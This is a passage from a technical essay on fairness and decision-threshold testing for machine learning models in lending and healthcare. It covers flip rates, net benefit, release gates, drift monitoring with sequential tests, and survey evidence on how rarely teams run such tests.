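| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **470** | **1,000** | **350** |

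At a threshold of 0.4, the bank lends to everyone with a score of 0.5 or 0.8. At 0.6, it lends only to those with 0.8. The gaps below use unrounded figures.

| Measure | A at 0.4 | B at 0.4 | Gap at 0.4 | A at 0.6 | B at 0.6 | Gap at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
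| Share of those approved who repay | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Raising the threshold widens the gap in true positive rates from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the model hasn't changed. The higher threshold denies loans to 150 more good borrowers in each group. That is 32% of the good borrowers in group A and 43% of those in group B, because more of group A's good borrowers have a score of 0.8.

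Raising the threshold to 0.6 affects other measures differently. The difference in selection rates stays at 0.20, while their ratio halves from 0.67 to 0.33. The gap in false positive rates shrinks, and approved applicants in both groups now repay equally often. So it makes no sense to call the higher threshold less fair without naming a measure. By the true positive rate, the most relevant measure for a lender, 0.6 is clearly worse.

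Everyone gets a loan at a threshold below 0.2, and nobody does above 0.8, so the gap in true positive rates is zero at both extremes. A bank that chose its threshold after seeing the gaps could pass any such test by lending to nobody. To prevent this, the bank has to settle the costs it uses to set the threshold before it sees the gaps.

### The threshold flip rate

The Sensitivity part of RISED, the framework by Bellibatlu and colleagues, tests the threshold with two measures. The threshold flip rate is the share of people whose decision changes when the threshold moves from its operating value *t*₀ to another value *t*. The boundary width is the share of people whose score is within a set distance of *t*₀ (0.05 by default).

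Suppose *t* is below *t*₀. Anyone who scores at least *t*₀ gets a positive decision at both thresholds, and anyone who scores below *t* gets a negative decision at both. Only people with scores from *t* up to *t*₀ are affected. If *F*(*t*) is the share of people who score below *t*, then

flip rate = *F*(*t*₀) − *F*(*t*).

If *t* is above *t*₀, the two terms swap places. Either way, the flip rate is the share of scores between the two thresholds. It doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether the changed decisions are better or worse. In the example above, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a flip rate of 30% in both groups, since 300 people in each have a score of 0.5, even though the change denies loans to a larger share of good borrowers in group B.

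RISED compares an operating threshold of 0.5 with 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 and sets a tolerance of 10% for the largest flip rate. Moving the threshold further from 0.5 can only increase the number of people whose decisions change, so the largest flip rate always occurs at 0.10 or 0.90, and the other 15 thresholds never affect the verdict. The tolerance for the boundary width is 15%.

### RISED's threshold results

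Six of the seven health models fail the flip-rate test, and none passes.

| Dataset | Largest flip rate (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial patients | 19.9% (18.3% to 21.7%) | fail |
| UCI Heart Disease | 34.4% (22.8% to 45.9%) | fail |
| Diabetes 130 | 49.1% (48.5% to 49.8%) | fail |
| NHIS 2023 | 32.5% (31.2% to 33.7%) | fail |
| NHIS 2024 | 22.5% (20.5% to 24.3%) | fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023 | 9.8% (7.8% to 11.6%) | inconclusive |
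| BRFSS 2024 | 64.2% (63.2% to 65.2%) | fail |

All seven models pass the boundary-width test despite these figures. For the artificial patients, moving the threshold by 0.05 changes only 2.0% of decisions in one direction and 1.6% in the other, for a total boundary width of 3.6%. The flip rate stays within the 10% tolerance for every threshold tested from 0.30 to 0.75. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe this model as locally robust but globally sensitive to the threshold.

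Their explanation of the worst result, on BRFSS, is harder to accept. They write that about two thirds of the people tested would be reclassified if the threshold shifted anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90, but that happens only at one end of the range. Moving the threshold to 0.45 or 0.55 changes at most 15% of decisions. They also attribute the result to scores crowded near the decision boundary because the 2024 survey had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. Losing those features probably did weaken the model, but the scores aren't crowded near 0.5. About 21% of the people in the data had heart disease, so a roughly calibrated model gives an average score of about 0.21. If 64% had scored between 0.5 and 0.9, the average would be at least 0.32. The people reclassified must therefore have scored between 0.1 and 0.5, where most scores would be expected at this base rate.

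The result also depends on the type of model. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three types on the artificial patients, with almost the same AUC, from 0.955 to 0.963. The models' largest flip rates were 18.6%, 19.9% and 30.6%. All three fail, but models that rank patients about equally well can spread their scores quite differently.

Outside medicine, the highest flip rate is 88.5%, for a model of the same German loans that scikit-learn used. The test set has only 200 people, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the result as a rough indication. A high flip rate isn't necessarily bad. In scikit-learn's experiment, moving the threshold far from 0.5 changed many decisions and reduced costs by 42%.

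### A good model that fails and a useless one that passes

The flip rate over this wide range can lead to the wrong conclusion, as two invented examples show. One model is perfectly calibrated and spreads its scores evenly between 0 and 1. The other gives everyone a score of 0.05, in a population where 5% have the outcome.

| | Evenly spread scores | 0.05 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.50 |
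| Flip rate between 0.1 and 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| Flip rate between 0.5 and 0.9 | 40% | 0% |
| Boundary width | 10% | 0% |
| Verdict on the flip rate | fail | pass |

The evenly spread model fails because it gives many people an intermediate probability, even though those probabilities are correct. The constant model passes because no threshold in the range separates any two people. It gives a doctor no information about any patient, and none of RISED's eight blocking criteria sets a minimum for overall AUC.

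Two equally useless models can get opposite results. A model that predicts the base rate for everyone has a flip rate of 0% if the base rate is 5% and 100% if it is 30%, because those base rates fall on opposite sides of 0.1.

The range is also too wide to describe any real choice. A threshold of 0.1 is right if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 is right if the reverse is true. A hospital may be unsure how bad the two errors are relative to each other, but it is unlikely to be that unsure.

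### A range that follows from the costs

It is better to derive the range from the costs. If the bank expects to lose between $650 and $750 on a default and to make between $250 and $350 on a good loan, the lowest plausible threshold is 650 / (650 + 350) = 0.65 and the highest is 750 / (750 + 250) = 0.75. If 12% of this month's applicants score between 0.65 and 0.75, the flip rate over this range is 12%, so at most 12% of decisions depend on which of these cost estimates is right. The bank can calculate this without waiting a year or more for outcomes, and could have a loan officer review the applications that score in this range.

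RISED's software also reports the largest flip rate between 0.30 and 0.70, a range Bellibatlu and colleagues call clinically realistic. Many medical thresholds are far lower. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) uses 15% for referring people to a diabetes prevention programme and 1.5%, the threshold in British and American screening, for lung cancer scans. RISED's operating threshold of 0.5 implies that a missed disease is no worse than a false alarm, and testing a range around 0.5 can't correct that.

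### Net benefit

Net benefit uses outcomes as well as scores. For *n* people and a threshold *t*, it is

NB(*t*) = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At the threshold, a decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting, so *t* × (benefit of a true positive) must equal (1 − *t*) × (harm of a false positive). The harm of one false positive is therefore *t* / (1 − *t*) times the benefit of one true positive.

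Suppose one default loses the bank as much as 1.5 good loans earn, which implies a threshold of 0.6. The table shows the results of applying four policies to the 2,000 applicants in groups A and B.

| Policy | Good loans | Defaults | Net benefit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| lend above 0.6 | 320 | 80 | 0.100 |
| lend above 0.4 | 620 | 380 | 0.025 |
| lend to everyone | 820 | 1,180 | −0.475 |
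| lend to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bank that used 0.4 would lose three quarters of the model's benefit, with no change in AUC. Net benefit also correctly distinguishes the two models for which the flip rate was misleading. The model with evenly spread scores does better than acting on everyone or on nobody at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the constant model never outperforms the better of those two policies.

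A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside curves for treating everyone and treating nobody. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across a range of thresholds. This helps when other measures disagree. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models of prostate cancer risk, one of which had the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was partly miscalibrated. AUC and calibration don't show which model would lead to better biopsy decisions.

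As with costs, a team should choose the range of thresholds before looking at the curve. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but specifies in advance that only those up to 0.30 count. Using a threshold of 0.05 means treating a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. At 0.30, the ratio is about 2.3.

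The choice of threshold range can reverse a comparison between models. Flores and colleagues compared four breast cancer prediction models, which doctors use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines have put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, adjusted for a 2% threshold, had the worst Brier score (the average squared difference between probability and outcome), at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, however, its average loss from wrong decisions was about 18% lower than theirs.

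In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) train models directly for net benefit at a chosen threshold. A team that does this has even more reason to test nearby thresholds, because a change in the guidelines could make the best model the worst. The adjusted breast cancer model did worse than the others once the range of thresholds became wide enough.

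### Comparing groups across the range

Ordinary net benefit can't be compared between groups with different base rates. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues explain that the formula leaves out the harm from the disease itself, which is the same whichever model a hospital uses. But that harm differs between groups. For example, treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in each group, even if one has five times as much disease as another.

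Elkan found a related flaw in the cost table that comes with the German loans. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged either way. Correcting this leaves the best threshold at 1/6 but changes comparisons between sets of customers. For example, a bank with four customers, one for each combination of good or bad and accepted or refused, loses 4 units in total, while a bank that accepts four good customers earns 4. Their results differ by 8 units, but the table gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

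Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues put the missing term back. Their subgroup net benefit is

sNB = 1 − π + λ × NB,

where π is the share of the group with the disease and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A group with no disease has a value of 1. They tested diabetes models on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health study, using a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58. The values below are per 10,000 people.

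| | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Gap | 421 | 373 | |

The model helps both groups and narrows the gap by 48. Without ethnicity as a feature, the model underestimated risk in the Asian group, so fewer people who needed the programme reached the threshold, and the group gained 32 less. Comparing selection rates would have given a very different impression, because a model that correctly refers more Asian people to the programme has unequal selection rates.

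The cost formula assumes that a hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. If it has too few scanners, it must raise the threshold, and giving more scans to one group then leaves fewer for the others. In the lung cancer data, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited scans to 3% of people and compared the most efficient ways to allocate them. The overall benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, but the benefit to the most deprived fifth of the population varied by 4.2.

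For a bank, the most direct fairness test is to measure each group's true positive rate at several thresholds in the plausible range. Suppose the gap between two groups' rates is 0.03 at a threshold of 0.65, 0.04 at 0.70 and 0.09 at 0.75, and the tolerance is 0.05. With enough data, the model would pass a test at 0.70 alone, but it would fail if a small rise in the cost of defaults moved the threshold to 0.75. The bank needs a confidence interval at each threshold, and the result will often be inconclusive for a group with few good borrowers.

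If the bank has been lending above 0.70, it can estimate the effect of raising the threshold from its own records, which show what happened to borrowers who scored between 0.70 and 0.75. It can't do the same for lowering the threshold, because it refused applicants who scored between 0.65 and 0.70 and so has no outcomes for them. It could lend to a random sample of these applicants, which would be cheap because they are close to the break-even point. With a $300 profit on a repaid loan and a $700 loss on a default, a calibrated score of 0.675 means an average loss of $25 per loan, so 500 such loans would cost the bank about $12,500.

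## Fairness checks at release and after deployment

A team can run a statistical fairness test before releasing a model, when a failure can still stop the release, or while the model is in use, when a failure can only raise an alert. A test before release uses past cases with known outcomes, which are often unavailable for live cases.

### A fairness test as a release gate

A fairness gate runs after every retraining, alongside the usual quality and safety checks. At a bank, the gate takes past borrowers' known outcomes, their groups (from the separate file that the model is never given), and their scores from both the new model and the one now in use. It applies the decision threshold the bank will use, so it has to run again if the bank changes that threshold, even if the model stays the same.

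Scoring the same borrowers with the served model and the new one makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the test set contains 500 good borrowers under 25. The served model would approve 400 of them and the new one 385, a drop of 3 percentage points. If the two figures came from different borrowers, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about −2 to 8 points. Because they come from the same borrowers, only changed decisions matter. If the new model refuses 20 borrowers the served model would approve, and approves 5 the served model would refuse, the interval runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the new model is clearly worse for this group.

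The bank has to decide in advance what to do with each result. Its rules might look like this.

| Gap between groups, against the tolerance | New model against the served one | Action |
|---|---|---|
| pass | no group clearly worse off | release |
| pass | one group clearly worse off | hold for review |
| inconclusive | no group clearly worse off | release to a limited share of applicants and collect outcomes |
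| inconclusive | one group clearly worse off | block |
| fail | any result | block, and review the served model too |

The last rule includes a review because blocking a new model can leave applicants with a less fair one. For example, the new model might have a gap of 0.08 while the served model has a gap of 0.12.

Someone also needs to be able to override the gate, since the model currently in production may be broken or the test data faulty. That person should be from outside the team that wants the release. Each override should have a written reason and an expiry date, so temporary exceptions don't become permanent.

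### A gate tested on heart patients

In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a fairness gate into a pipeline that teams can reuse for different models. The gate blocks a model if its demographic parity difference or equalized odds difference between men and women exceeds 0.05 on the validation set. They tried the pipeline on three heart disease datasets, with 303, 270 and 70,000 records.

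On the 303 records, the first model had a demographic parity difference of 0.31, far above the tolerance. Reweighting the training data reduced the difference to 0.04, so the new model passed. Accuracy fell only from 88% to 86%. The fairness audit took 41 seconds, so computing time is no reason to skip it.

The evidence that the corrected model is fair is much weaker. The validation set held a fifth of the records, or about 61 patients. Even if half were women and the model predicted disease for half of each sex, the gap between the sexes in predicted disease rates would have a standard error of about 0.13. A model with no true gap would then meet the tolerance only about three times in ten. Changing one patient's prediction would move the gap by 0.03. The gate reports no confidence interval and cannot return an inconclusive verdict. The dataset of 70,000 records was large enough, but all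 three models passed there without correction, so it provides no example of the gate blocking a model.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The first model had an equalized odds difference of 0, so its gap of 0.31 in positive predictions means that base rates differed by at least 0.31. The corrected model's error rates differed by at most 0.03. With that gap in base rates, its demographic parity difference could be 0.04 only if its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by no more than about 0.23. A model that distinguished sick patients from healthy ones so poorly would be unlikely to be 86% accurate.

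After release, the pipeline retrains the model if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, exceeds 0.20. This can't replace a fairness check, because even a complete change in the data of a group that makes up 10% of patients moves the statistic for the whole population by at most 0.10. Hossain and colleagues tested the post-release stage in a 30-day simulation. They describe a demographic parity difference of 0.07 during monitoring as compliant, although their gate would have blocked a model with that gap.

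### When separate decision thresholds help

When a model fails the gate, one common remedy is to leave the model unchanged and give each group its own decision threshold. The system then has to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that this calls for explicit legal and ethical oversight.

Narla tested this remedy with ThresholdOptimizer, a tool from the free library Fairlearn. The eight evaluations cover criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm business loans, a benchmark collection, healthcare and school grades. Two of them use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. Each evaluation used two or three types of model, for a total of 21 combinations of evaluation and model.

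| Initial gap in selection rates | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In one of the best cases, the remedy cut a law school model's gap from 0.351 to 0.030. It failed on five of the large gaps, but those failures all disappeared under one of two checks on the measurements.

Four of them came from tiny groups, such as the eight criminal defendants described earlier. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed.

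The fifth was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which predicted whether students would do well in mathematics. It had fitted its training records perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records did not suit new students, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.007. The same change reversed the one failure in the middle row. But for the other two types of model on these two datasets, held-out thresholds narrowed the gap by less than thresholds chosen on the training records had.

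The evidence that the remedy harms nearly fair models is thin. The four combinations come from only two datasets, and in one of the three that got worse, the gap only rose from 0.018 to 0.019. The largest increase, from 0.009 to 0.031, still left the gap well below 0.1, a common limit for an acceptable difference. The advice to measure the gap first is sensible, but these results don't show how small the gap has to be before the remedy stops helping.

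The original models in the comparison used the default decision threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer applied a fairness constraint and also chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases. Some of the change in selection rates and accuracy may therefore not come from the fairness constraint. The tool also decides some cases at random, so a bank that used it could give two identical applicants different answers. Narla's results varied between identical runs until the program fixed the random seed.

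Roy and colleagues chose thresholds on separate data from the start and reduced the equalized odds difference in all 48 of their test runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Their patients were synthetic, and 0.22 is still a large gap. In the same experiment, recalibrating the scores for each group improved calibration in 33 runs but reduced the equalized odds difference in only 19. A team that has repaired a model therefore has to repeat the release check with the original measure, because improving one measure may not improve another.

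### What a team can measure on live cases

Once the model is in use, the bank can calculate some measures at once and others only after years.

| Measure for each group | Outcomes needed | When a bank can calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| selection rate, average score | none | the same day |
| share of approved applicants who repay | those of approved applicants | after 12 to 36 months |
| calibration | those of approved applicants | after 12 to 36 months, and only above the decision threshold |
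| true and false positive rates | those of approved and refused applicants | never, unless it also lends to some applicants it would normally refuse |

All of these measures require the bank to know which group each applicant belongs to.

A wider gap in selection rates is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what has changed. The bank can run the current model on an old test set and compare the gap with the one at launch. If a retrained model has a wider gap on the same cases, the model is at least part of the cause. If the gap is unchanged, the applicants have probably changed, and rolling back the model may not help.

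Live monitoring can only describe decisions the system has already made. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of fairness in running systems, explains that without assumptions about how the environment changes, a monitor can easily measure fairness over a finite period but not in the long run.

### Scheduled checks with confidence intervals

Amazon SageMaker Clarify is a cloud service that measures differences between groups on a schedule. In an example from AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, it calculates the difference in selection rates every two days, with an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1. Because two days of data may contain few cases, Clarify also calculates a confidence interval by bootstrapping. It raises an alert only if the whole interval is outside the allowed range.

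Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a week, 200 of them from people under 25. A two-day window then contains about 57 younger applicants and 229 older ones. If the model approves 60% of the younger applicants and 80% of the older ones, the gap is 0.20, twice the limit. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34 and overlaps the allowed range, so Clarify raises no alert. AWS says such an overlap means that the true value is probably within the range. That interpretation is too generous here, since most of the interval is outside the range.

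An alert would require an estimated gap of about 0.24. If the true gap is 0.20, about three windows in ten produce an alert, so the first alert comes after about a week on average. If the true gap is 0.12, only about 5% of windows do, compared with 2.5% for a model exactly at the limit. A four-week window would give much narrower intervals, but the bank would wait a month for each result.

Missing results need an alert too. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*, Clarify does not publish errors or empty values to Amazon's alert service. If a fault removed every applicant's age from the records, the bank might see no bad results for age groups only because none had been published.

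AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, as announced in its *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can continue to use it, but AWS plans no new features and advises others to calculate the measures in their own code. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes a replacement that compares selection rates and error rates between groups and can match late outcomes to earlier predictions. Teams choose their own tolerance and receive an alert when a gap exceeds it. The instructions for these alerts don't include a confidence interval, so a team that follows them exactly will get many false alarms for small groups.

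### Adding up small excesses

Clarify judges each window separately, so it can miss a small excess that lasts for months. A cumulative-sum monitor adds up the excesses instead. Narla's version starts at zero and updates a running total S after each window *t*:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + gap − 0.11).

The 0.11 is the 0.1 convention plus a slack of 0.01. The monitor raises an alert when the total exceeds 0.1. A steady gap of 0.16 adds 0.05 per window, so the total reaches 0.15 and triggers an alert in the third window. Windows with a gap below 0.11 reduce the total, but never below zero.

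| Steady gap | Added per window | First alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | nothing | never |
| 0.12 | 0.01 | window 11 |
| 0.13 | 0.02 | window 6 |
| 0.16 | 0.05 | window 3 |
| 0.22 | 0.11 | window 1 |

Narla had no live data, so the experiment simulated the drift. In each of the 21 combinations, the gap started at its corrected value and moved 60% of the way back to its original value. Nine models triggered an alert within two steps of deployment, before the simulated drift, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. Three of those nine gaps would have been below 0.1 under one of the two measurement checks. Another five models triggered an alert seven or eight steps into the drift, but all five used the law school data. The remaining seven never triggered one, including a model whose gap reached about 0.13 too late for the excess to add up to an alert. Because Narla set the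 size of each drift in advance, the experiment can't show how often real models become less fair.

The formula also does not account for sampling error in the estimated gaps. If the true gap is 0.10 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, as in the bank's two-day windows, a single window has about a 6% chance of raising the total from zero to above the limit. Small excesses adding up over several windows would cause further false alarms.

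Roy and colleagues measured this problem with a similar monitor on synthetic patients. Partway through each of 48 runs, they made the model miss a growing share of the sick patients in a disadvantaged group. Each window contained 1,200 patients. They set the alert limit at a multiple of the standard deviation of the gap in earlier windows.

| Alert limit | Deteriorations detected, out of 48 | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
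|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 11 | 52 |

With weekly windows, the strictest limit would cause one false alarm a year, and the loosest would cause one every ten weeks. But the strictest limit took longer to detect a deterioration, 2.9 windows on average compared with 1.5 for the loosest.

The results depended heavily on the population. Roy and colleagues generated three sets of simulated patients for each disease. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed deteriorations came from another. A bank that copied another lender's alert limit could therefore get far more false alarms, or far fewer true alarms, than that lender did.

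### The cost of testing again and again

If a bank runs an ordinary significance test on new applicants every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors whose output is correct with high probability at each step from monitors whose outputs are all correct with high probability over the whole run. A weekly 95% interval gives only the first, weaker guarantee.

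Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed tests for continuous monitoring, based on the idea of a bet. In a simple version, the bank starts with an imaginary $1 and pairs each younger applicant with an older one. After each pair, it multiplies its money by

1 + 0.2 × (*d* − 0.05),

where *d* is 1 if the model approves only the older applicant, −1 if it approves only the younger one, and 0 otherwise. The 0.05 is the tolerance. If older applicants' selection rate is at most 0.05 higher, the bank can't expect to make money, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The bank can therefore check after every pair and declare a violation at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long it continues. If the model approves 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones, this takes about 140 pairs, or less than a week's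 applications.

A bank that tests several groups can run one bet per group and raise the target. With four groups the target is $80, and reaching it takes about 50% more pairs. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which uses such tests to find groups that report unusually many harms, also found that correcting for several groups only modestly increases the time needed.

Tests that can stop early still need a lot of data when a gap is close to the tolerance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested income models one case at a time, with a tolerance of 0.05 and at most 4,000 cases. The audits needed about 200 cases on average to detect a gap of 0.17 in selection rates between men and women. For a gap of 0.09, they needed about 2,400, and over a quarter were inconclusive. For gaps of about 0.08 in true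 positive rates, 70% to 80% of audits were inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule does not guarantee exact error rates.

Teams often test many versions of a model on the same data before release, which makes it more likely that an unfair version will pass the release gate. Suppose every version has a true gap of 0.08, the standard error is 0.02, and the gate passes any estimate below 0.05. Each version then has about a 7% chance of passing. If the team tested ten versions, each on new data, at least one would pass 50% of the time. Reusing one test set lowers that chance because the errors are similar across versions, but if the set makes the model look fair, many unfair versions may pass. Requiring the whole 95% interval to be within the 0.05 tolerance reduces the chance for ten versions to about 0.3%. The team should still record how many versions it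 tried and keep a second test set for the final check.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An outside audit can take months, and by the time it ends the model's owner may have replaced the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this problem for the gap in selection rates between groups. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the class of models it may switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap and looks for models in that class with nearly the same gap. A weak audit has to find one such model, while a strong audit has to find all of them, which would tell the owner which updates leave the gap nearly unchanged.

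For a class of *N* models, they prove that a weak audit needs at most on the order of

(18 / ε²) × ln(8*N* / δ)

cases, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Taken literally, with 1,000 models and both values at 0.05, the formula gives about 86,000 cases, or well over a year of applications at the bank. Allowing a million models raises this to 136,000, while halving the permitted error raises it to 345,000. Precision therefore costs much more than a wider choice of models. The formula is an upper bound, so an actual audit may need far fewer cases.

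For infinite classes, the number of cases depends on how many patterns of decisions the models can produce across the two groups. Ajarra and Basu show that the measure of these patterns never exceeds the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. They prove that no audit of this kind can work if the VC dimension is infinite, though they note that practical models have a finite one.

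In their experiments, the owner replaced a logistic regression, a simple linear model, with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on data about criminal defendants and 0.008 on data about students. Both errors exceed the upper limit of 0.005 reported in the text, and 0.023 is almost half of a 0.05 tolerance.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would show only that an update preserves the gap, which may already have been too large. The result also assumes that the applicants stay the same. The bank would still have to run its own release checks on every update, because a new model can have the same selection rates while refusing more good borrowers from one group.

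## Why these tests are rarely included

Nobody has counted how many deployed machine learning systems undergo a statistical fairness test or a test of the decision threshold. Researchers have read test code, searched public software projects and interviewed practitioners, and their results suggest that both tests are uncommon, though the evidence about why is less complete.

### How rare the tests are

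Many teams lack even ordinary readiness tests. When Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen Google teams, no test was in place at more than 80% of them, although at least half the teams had started on most tests. Far fewer teams had an integration test of the whole pipeline, and those that did often left out training. The test for training/serving skew was one of the rarest, even though Breck and colleagues thought it might be the most important. They don't say how many teams tested for inclusion or measured quality on slices. Some clearly hadn't, including the speech team that believed its system couldn't be biased.

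Openja and colleagues read the test code of 11 open-source projects, including a self-driving system, a speech recogniser and deepchem, a library for drug discovery. In seven of the projects, they labelled between 0.3% and 6.3% of the tests "bias and fairness". These figures overstate fairness testing, because the label also covers overfitting and "inductive bias", the assumptions built into a learning algorithm. Tests of overfitting and inductive bias were especially common in deepchem, which had the highest share of tests with this label. Other tests with the label switch a network layer's bias parameter on and off, but that parameter is a number the layer adds to its output and is unrelated to fairness. None of the examples they explain compares groups of people, and none of the tests with this label monitors a running system.

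Tests of decision thresholds made up 0.48% of all tests on average. One of them generates random predictions, applies a threshold of 0.5 and checks that the code picks the more likely of two classes. This would catch a programming error, but it would still pass if the consequences of each kind of error made 0.7 a better threshold.

Some of these projects had little reason to test for fairness. A program that composes music, for example, doesn't make decisions about applicants. The projects are also a poor guide to the private code of banks and hospitals.

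Developers who use fairness software are mostly learning how it works. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, found 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. About 71% were tutorials or explorations. The other 60 addressed real problems, most often monitoring or credit approval. Only 43% of the 204 used a library after evaluating the model, the stage at which a release gate would run. Sixty is a tiny number among GitHub's more than 420 million repositories, but the search missed private code and fairness tests that teams wrote without a library.

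Much of the available fairness software is also no longer actively maintained. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) identified 62 open-source fairness tools and found that developers were still actively maintaining only 32% of them in 2024.

Interview studies have found similar results. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people working on four AI projects at one South American software company. Most of the fairness testing they described was improvised. For example, one team showed its system people with different skin tones and watched how it responded. Data scientists and programmers ran most of the checks, with little involvement from professional testers. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in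 the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries and also found inconsistent practices. People who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than most, so typical practice may be worse.

Older surveys suggest that the problem isn't new and that other practices were neglected too. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 313 practitioners about 29 practices. "Enforce Fairness and Privacy" ranked 21st by adoption, ahead of testing the code that computes features (23rd) and automated regression tests (27th). Because the item combined fairness with privacy, the survey doesn't show how either would have ranked alone. *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2021) found low adoption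 of 14 further practices, including tests for bias, but had only 42 complete responses.

### Deadlines and tools

The best-documented reason for skipping fairness tests is that other work comes first. The practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. At the South American company, one person told de Souza Santos and colleagues that pressure for quick results had "impaired the critical analysis of the bias". The company was working on facial recognition and sign-language translation, where a model that works badly for some people is an obvious risk. But interviewees give only the reasons they are willing to share, and someone who thought fairness was unimportant might also blame a deadline.

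Google's experience suggests that convenience strongly affects which tests teams run. Many of the teams Breck and colleagues met used canary releases, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software found its first canary release so painful that it vowed never to do another. Breck and colleagues therefore recommended building the neglected skew test into a shared platform, so that many teams could use it without each building their own.

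The same approach could work for fairness. Hossain and colleagues built an automated gate that shows comparing groups takes very little computing time once a team has the group data, a measure and a tolerance. Deadlines are therefore a weak excuse for not rerunning an existing test, but they better explain why teams never create one, because obtaining the data and agreeing on the measure and tolerance can take months.

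### Roots in reliability work

Readiness rubrics grew out of concerns about maintenance, and Breck and colleagues drew heavily on ad-click prediction. This history is a plausible but unproven explanation for why the rubric covers fairness so little. Engineers who have spent years dealing with stale models and broken features will naturally write tests for those problems.

The history may also explain why the rubric has no test of the decision threshold. An advertising system typically multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the advertiser's bid and ranks the ads by the result. Nobody has to choose a minimum score for accepting an ad, so engineers who learned from such systems could overlook the threshold.

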